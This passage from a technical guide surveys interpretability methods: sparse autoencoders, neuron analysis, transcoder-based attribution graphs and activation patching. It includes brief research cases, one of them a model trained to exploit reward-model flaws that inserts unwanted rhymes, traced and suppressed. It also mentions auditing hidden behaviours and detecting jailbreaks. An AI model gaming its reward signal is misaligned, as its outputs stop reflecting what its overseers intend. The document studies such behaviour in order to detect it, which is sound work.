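The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation. The dictionaries are big. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

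Suppose a toy dictionary has three latents in two dimensions. The rows of W_e equal the latents' directions, every entry of b_e is −0.5, and b_d is (0.1, 0.2). If the activation h is (3.1, 2.2), then h − b_d is (3, 2).

| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas" | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "City" | (0, 1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Law" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.4 − 0.5 = −3.9 | 0 |

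The SAE represents this activation as 2.5 of "Texas" plus 1.5 of "city". The reconstruction is (2.6, 1.7), which is too small by 0.5 in each coordinate. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Values of 3 and 2 would have reconstructed h perfectly, but the loss would have been 5. The penalty therefore causes the SAE to underestimate how strongly each latent is present, a bias that top-k SAEs avoid.

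### Reading a puzzling prompt

A stuck researcher often doesn't need to train an SAE. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides trained SAEs for the open Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia shows labels and example texts for the latents of many public SAEs. The researcher runs the puzzling prompt, passes the residual stream at a middle layer through the SAE's encoder, and lists the active latents by strength. The researcher then repeats this with a control prompt that differs only in the puzzling element and compares the two lists.

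Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers the same question with "stop" in place of "kill". Latents for programming and how-to questions would probably be active on both prompts. If a latent labelled "violence" is active only on the first, the researcher can test whether it contributes to the refusal by removing its direction and checking whether the model still refuses.

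Real lists are messier. Conmy and Nanda compared "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly" in GPT-2 XL, using an SAE with 131,072 latents. These were the strongest latents on "weddings" after they allowed for the second prompt:

| What the latent seemed to represent | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| "Wedding" or "weddings" | 63.1 |
| "Wedding" or "weddings" again | 37 |
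| Plurals | 25 |
| Nothing they could interpret | 23 |
| "dings" as the end of "Weddings" | 14 |

Most of these latents make sense, but they add little beyond the meaning of the word itself. The first prompt was also two tokens shorter, so Conmy and Nanda padded it with spaces, and a latent for spaces came out at 64, stronger than any on the list. Writing the control prompt with the same number of tokens avoids this.

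They then built a steering vector from only the latents they could interpret on the first prompt, and it worked much worse than the original vector. Adding a few of the strongest latents from the end of the control prompt improved it drastically, though they weren't sure why. This is a reason to also read the latents that are active only on the control prompt, and to be suspicious of a neat explanation based on the latents that happen to have good labels.

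Strongly active latents are safer to start with. In the same progress update, Lewis Smith kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower procedure for finding the latents' values. For the latent he plotted, the two methods agreed closely when it was strongly active and barely at all when it was weakly active.

### Splitting, absorption and residue

The two wedding latents are an example of splitting, in which several latents encode nearly the same concept. A latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If the researcher removes only one of them, the others may sustain the behaviour, making the concept look unimportant.

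Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general latent for words starting with L, which can fail to activate on "lion" when "lion" has its own latent. This happens because of the sparsity penalty. If the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours a "lion" latent that includes "starts with L". The general latent still works on "ladder" and "lemon", and its top examples look right. But its inactivity on a particular word doesn't show that the model failed to represent the first letter.

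SAEs also leave out some of the activation. When Conmy and Nanda replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 XL's average prediction loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. Setting the activations to zero raised it above 10, so by the usual measure the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this measure makes SAEs look far better than they are. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though the conversion to compute is hard to do well.

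What the researcher is looking for may be in the residue, h − h′, which has no labels. A quick check is to run the puzzling prompt with h′ in place of h. If the odd behaviour disappears, the latents probably leave out something the behaviour depends on.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. They matched each latent in one SAE to a partner in the other, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

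SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 latents when trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and only 30% of 131,000 when trained on one in Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than top-k SAEs.

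Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but the second SAE had no close match for it. Any one SAE is therefore likely to lack some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had initialized every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection with the same random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

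*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the instability look less serious. The study found that, across models, layers and types of SAE, the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them also span reproducible low-dimensional spaces, which each SAE divides differently. One would expect this for something like the days of the week, which lie on a circle, because two SAEs can span the same plane with different, equally correct pairs of directions.

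A researcher whose explanation depends on one latent can look for a similar latent in a second SAE for the same layer, if one exists. If no single latent matches, it helps to check whether a small group of latents covers the same direction before giving up on it.

### Tests that lowered expectations

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on practical uses of SAEs. Their main test was to detect harmful requests hidden in types of jailbreak absent from the training data. They had expected a probe on a few interpretable latents to pick up fewer accidental correlations, but ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAEs did worse. SAEs had almost no room to beat the linear probes, but they could have matched them. The result agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found on 113 datasets. The DeepMind team moved its effort away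 from basic SAE research.

Two other groups tested whether the standard measures of SAE quality are informative. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies have learned nothing about language. They had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE, then scored each label by how well a model could use it to tell whether marked tokens activated the latent.

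On the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained ones. A control in which each token got a fresh random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. The random copies probably scored well because a random network still gives a word like "serendipitous" roughly its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a latent for that word and a labelling model can easily describe it. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent, they found that latents became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. So SAEs may well find something that training put there, but a good average label score can't show it. Latents that respond to the same idea in different words are better evidence.

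Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Real features aren't random and independent like these, so the percentages may not carry over, but the bias toward common features is a problem for anyone investigating a rare behaviour.

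They then made deliberately handicapped SAEs for real models. In one, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, the encoder did. In a third, the "soft-frozen" SAE, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the paper's main comparisons:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
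| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is less damaging than it looks, because the closest results come from the soft-frozen SAE, whose directions aren't fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction that training prefers. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only 0.02 with that preferred direction. When the decoder or encoder was fully fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and 0.60 respectively, and the editing scores fell to around 0.6.

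The label scores also depend on which texts activate a latent. The encoder determines this, so fixing the decoder doesn't lower the scores much. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. But in one comparison, a probe on the single best latent scored 0.65 with a random encoder and 0.70 with a trained one. Among tens of thousands of random patterns, a few will match almost any concept by luck, so it isn't impressive when a search through a dictionary finds one latent that fits.

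### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but think they apply more narrowly than critics assume. In the probing and steering tests, the researcher names a concept and the SAE has to detect or produce it. SAEs are at a disadvantage in these tests because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, someone studying why people click on some news headlines can look for latents that predict clicks and learn that surprise matters, which they might not have thought to test.

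This fits the experience of Nanda's team, described in the section on steering. So a stuck researcher can use the dictionary to get an idea, then build a probe or a difference-of-means vector to test it.

The argument explains why SAEs lose at probing. It doesn't account for the random-baseline results, since a dictionary of readable labels could suggest ideas unrelated to the model. Simpler methods can also find unknown concepts. An ordinary probe, for example, exposed the punctuation flaw in one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. A fair test would give the same texts to a language model and ask it for hypotheses.

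A large dictionary also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a researcher has five prompts that cause a behaviour and five that don't, and ranks the prompts by how strongly each latent activates. A latent unrelated to the behaviour has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking the first five above the other five. If a thousand such latents are active on all ten prompts, about four will separate the two sets perfectly by luck. To rule these out, the researcher can write new prompts and check which latents still separate the two sets.

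### One list for a whole turn

Even a short transcript produces too many latent activations to read. If a reply has 300 tokens and 50 latents are active on each, there are 15,000 values, many of them about syntax or individual words. To reduce this number, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. This leaves about 50 active latents for the whole reply.

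An ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE were trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits. The strongest latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a researcher would want to know.

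Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two lists on other turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with those latents, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often name specific words. A judge's preference doesn't establish that a description is accurate, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The method seems best for deciding which turn to look at. The researcher then needs token-level readings to find where in the turn something happened.

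### Going back to neurons

If the recent work on neurons is right, a researcher may not need a learned dictionary for the MLP layers. Each neuron adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, so

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact. The neurons are also part of the model itself, whereas an SAE's features can change if the SAE is retrained.

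By November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce had found that neurons are about as sparse as SAE latents, and Cammarata's audits in October 2026 suggested that most neurons have one main function. Cammarata thinks many neurons that appear to mix unrelated ideas started with one idea and expanded to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

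*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Research agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is easy, but the agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive.

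Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' vectors and see what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about the Gospel writer, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John, so someone who read only the activating texts would probably think the neuron represents several unrelated concepts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to that fact.

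The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle than their meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. That is an average of about 4,600 for each of the largest model's 62 layers, while a typical SAE has at most a few hundred active latents. The Qwen result also looks less sparse when the count includes a shared MLP that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, because their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These results don't contradict Arora and colleagues, since explaining one output may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

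A researcher who is stuck usually cares about one output, and can shorten the list of neurons with a control prompt, as with SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

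So for a question about what an MLP contributes, it is reasonable to skip the SAE, especially if nobody has published one for the model. Training one is feasible, since each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one A100, but that is a long time for someone who only wants an idea. Neurons are less helpful when the question is about everything present at a token, because the residual stream also contains the starting vector and whatever attention has brought from other positions, and a list of neurons covers neither. For that question, it is still worth spending an hour on a public SAE, and another on one of the lenses, which need no labels.

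## Attribution graphs: tracing how features produce an output

On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a sparse autoencoder might list "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" among the active latents. The list doesn't show whether the model used "Texas" to reach the answer, "Austin". An attribution graph shows such connections. Its nodes are input tokens, likely output tokens, and latents active at particular token positions, and each edge has a number for how much one node contributes to another.

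### Replacing the MLPs

SAE latents are hard to connect across layers because an MLP's nonlinear function lies between them, which makes the effect of one latent on another depend on everything else in the activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

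Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, then

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

predicted MLP output at layer k = D₁,ₖ a₁ + D₂,ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖ aₖ

Here Eₖ is the encoder for layer k, and Dⱼ,ₖ is the decoder from layer j to layer k. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because models often amplify the same information at successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at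 layer 1.

Replacing every MLP at once gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their recorded values.

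The local model gives exactly the original model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is only because the error terms add back everything the transcoder fails to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

### Edges and pruning

The only nonlinearity left in the local model is each latent's threshold, so the input to a latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

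edge = (activation of s) × (change in t's input per unit of s)

The second factor is fixed for a given prompt. It combines the directions that s adds to the residual stream, any attention heads that carry them to another position, and the encoder row of t. Here is an invented example in which the target is a latent that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
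| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 4.7. If the threshold is 3, the "Austin" latent is active at 4.7. Without "Texas", its input would be 2.7, which is below the threshold, so its activation would be 0. Removing "Texas" therefore lowers the activation by 4.7, although its edge is only 2. An edge measures how much a source contributed on this prompt, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing that source.

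Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, "Texas" supplies 2/4.7, or 43%, of the input to the "Austin" latent. If that latent supplies 60% of the input to the final answer, the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.43 × 0.60, or about 26%. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a latent that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

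A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. The researcher labels each latent by reading the texts that activate it, then groups latents that play the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would save some of this manual work.

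Labels at this stage are easy to get wrong. When Haiku 3.5 added 36 and 59, the example texts for one latent suggested that it detected sums ending in 5. Plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few subjects allow, showed that it detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. After grouping, the graph had one chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also had direct positive edges from "Dallas" latents to "Austin" latents, which suggested a memorised association working alongside the two-step route.

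Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of the "Texas" group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital.

In the best test, researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and took the latents for California from it. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so at this intervention strength the replaced middle step outweighed any direct association between Dallas and Austin. Some swaps needed stronger interventions, particularly when the replacement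 wasn't a US state.

The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other latents. Ameisen and colleagues note that an intervention on one latent will almost automatically have the predicted effect on latents directly connected to it, because the edge between them was calculated from the same fixed weights. Only effects further along the chain can really contradict the graph. The tests are also lenient because the researchers chose intervention strengths by trial and error, often picked the range of layers with the largest effect, and, in the case studies in *Circuit Tracing*, kept attention fixed.

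### How closely the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their judgement of their own method. Even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the fidelity of the method on an 18-layer research model:

| Comparison | Result |
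| --- | --- |
| Next token from the full replacement model, without error terms | Same as the original on about 50% of prompts |
| Influence of one latent on another in the graph, compared with the effect of removing it | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Response of the two models to the same disturbance, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| The same response, several layers later | Much less similar |

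The first row excludes prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on its own prompts. Agreement on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another, so researchers should measure it on prompts like the one they are studying.

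The last two rows are more worrying for long chains because the errors compound. A graph may be right about each neighbouring pair of latents but wrong about how the first latent affects the last. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the local model can't adjust its normalisation when something changes.

### Why attention looked where it did

The biggest omission comes from freezing attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model picked the right option. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially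 useless".

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A head's score for attending from one position to another, before softmax, is

score = q · Wk

where q and k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs write q as a sum of latents aᵢfᵢ and k as a sum bⱼgⱼ, then, apart from biases and reconstruction errors, the score is a sum over pairs:

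score = sum of aᵢbⱼ(fᵢ · Wgⱼ)

The largest terms show which pairs of latents made the head attend there. At the second "Aunt", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the latent for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally" only in those heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" latents on the right option.

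This fills much of the gap, but it makes other parts of the graph less reliable. To tell which head carried an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so the edges through the MLPs are no longer linear. Because of the softmax, a head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for the others, and the method has no automatic way to find what made the head ignore those other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits up a head's queries and keys in another way, by finding small subspaces in which the two match.

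### Silent latents and error terms

A graph normally contains only active latents, but inactive latents can also help explain an answer. Haiku 3.5 has "can't answer" latents that are active by default on questions, and latents for familiar people suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are missing from the graph, even though the model answers partly because they are off. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A control prompt like this is the most practical way to find suppressed latents, since there are tens of millions of inactive latents, too many to test by hand.

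Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the team couldn't find where the refusal came from.

A missing latent is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no latent for some of the rhyme words. Transcoders share other faults with SAEs, such as splitting one concept into several latents.

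### When the transcoder takes a different route

A transcoder can predict every MLP output perfectly and still get there by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this on a two-layer network with weights set by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs without activating any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer, so a graph made from it would have omitted the intermediate step of computing the two XORs.

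The sparsity penalty encourages a cross-layer transcoder to reuse an active latent across later layers, because this adds little or nothing to the penalty, while activating another latent in a later layer adds more. The evidence from real models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but was spread evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

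One commenter on an earlier version of the work argued that a transcoder taking a different route from the model matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The toy experiment didn't test this. The commenter's standard is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a model really calculates an intermediate result, because the transcoder can remove that step.

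A cross-layer transcoder is biased towards shortcuts, and the two-step chain through Texas in the Dallas graph is more credible because it appeared despite this bias. The swap also supports the chain independently. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin are more doubtful, since the transcoder could have created some of them by skipping a step. Making a second graph with per-layer transcoders is a sensible check, although those transcoders can be unfaithful too.

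A graph of all the model's MLP neurons avoids the problem, since it needs no transcoder and no error terms. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, graphs made from the most active neurons were clearly worse than those from either kind of transcoder. This selection may have put neurons at a disadvantage, since a weakly active neuron can still matter for the answer. Arora and colleagues' later results on sparsity make neurons more attractive, but attention still has to be explained separately.

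### Replications and public tools

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review of circuits research. By then, several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs mostly made sense, but some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the latents. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, though according to the review the difference wasn't dramatic.

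The review also calls each graph an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers on a spiral and use it to add them by something like trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead show separate latents for particular combinations of digits, possibly because training rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs and not for preserving geometry.

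Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful test because researchers already knew roughly what the graph should contain. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to predict a later year. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph revealed latents that promote larger numbers, without the original study's laborious experiments. It also revealed an unexpected latent that promoted even years after odd ones and, in ordinary text, activated on the "and" in phrases such as "pros and cons".

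The results were messier than the known mechanism. One latent contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, and another influential latent promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task. The highest-ranked latent for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, even though its top example texts suggested that it made a real comparison. Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch. The team had selected latents using a single prompt, so averaging over many starting years might have removed some of the irrelevant ones.

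The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets users set latents to new values and see how the output changes. By August 2025 it supported Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia lets users make the same kind of graph without writing code, and they had made over 7,000 by then.

### When to open one

An attribution graph is useful for studying the steps a model takes to reach an answer, such as whether it works out an intermediate fact or recalls the answer directly. A lens can show more quickly that "Texas" is present, but it doesn't show what caused it or what effect it had.

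The output should be a single token, because each graph explains one prediction. For a longer behaviour, the researcher can trace the token where it begins. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers automatically during training. After a one-line poem, the model often added an unwanted rhyme beginning "And now". They traced "And" and found that latents about reward models' biases contributed to it. Suppressing these latents cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. For chains of thought, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes a graph for each reasoning step and compares the structure of the graphs for sound and faulty steps.

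The prompt should be short because the number of nodes grows with its length. The August 2025 review listed graphs for prompts thousands of tokens long as an open problem. Researchers can limit the work by tracing only the most influential latents, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) did with a cap of 7,500, but they still have to interpret those latents.

It also helps a great deal if transcoders for the model already exist. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, used the released Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) make the training easier to set up, but a researcher who is stuck would usually do better to reproduce the behaviour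 on a model that already has transcoders.

The researcher should first check how much of the influence comes from error terms. If they dominate, or if the answer's main input is a copy of the same word from earlier in the prompt, the graph probably won't explain the behaviour. Otherwise, the researcher can make a second graph for a prompt that differs in one fact, as with Dallas and Oakland, and look for latents that change with that fact. Swapping those latents directly tests the proposed step, and the intervention tools in *circuit-tracer* are enough to try it.

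## Patching, ablation and controls: testing a guess

Lindsey and colleagues tested the step through Texas by swapping latents between two prompts, which requires a transcoder for the model. Activation patching can test the same kind of guess on the model's own activations. The researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. Patching requires no training and works at any layer, position or component, so it is a natural next step after using a lens, a probe or an attribution graph to find a place to look.

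### Patching position by position

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". It helps if they have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt (the Colosseum) and save its activations.
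3. Run the model on the changed prompt (the Louvre), but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Researchers often put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

recovered fraction = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed)

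If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the changed prompt and 1 after patching, the recovered fraction is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the patch moved the model halfway from "Paris" to "Rome".

An invented sweep over the residual stream of a 32-layer model might look like this:

| Layer | Patch at the landmark | Patch at "is" | Patch at "in" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
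| 12 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row would look like this for any model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching the final position after the last layer, or every position of a single layer, gives a recovery of exactly 1. The change around layer 18 is the informative part, because information about the landmark seems to move to the final position there. The researcher would next patch individual attention heads and MLPs near that layer.

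Patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that detects English, landmarks or location will score zero, even if the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the prompt's language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what determines which fact it recalls.

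They also recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so probabilities can overstate the effect of some patches and understate the effect of others. But a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the logit difference. It could make "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely, which moves the difference from −2 to 0 and gives a recovered fraction of 0.33. The researcher should check that the logit for "Rome" went up, not just that the logit for "Paris" went down.

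### Patching in and patching out

The procedure above patches clean activations into the changed run, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, replacing clean activations with changed ones to take the information out of the clean run. This tests whether the activations are necessary. The results can differ completely. Suppose a later component needs input from components A and B, or can work with either one:

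| Experiment on A alone | Needs both A and B | Needs either A or B |
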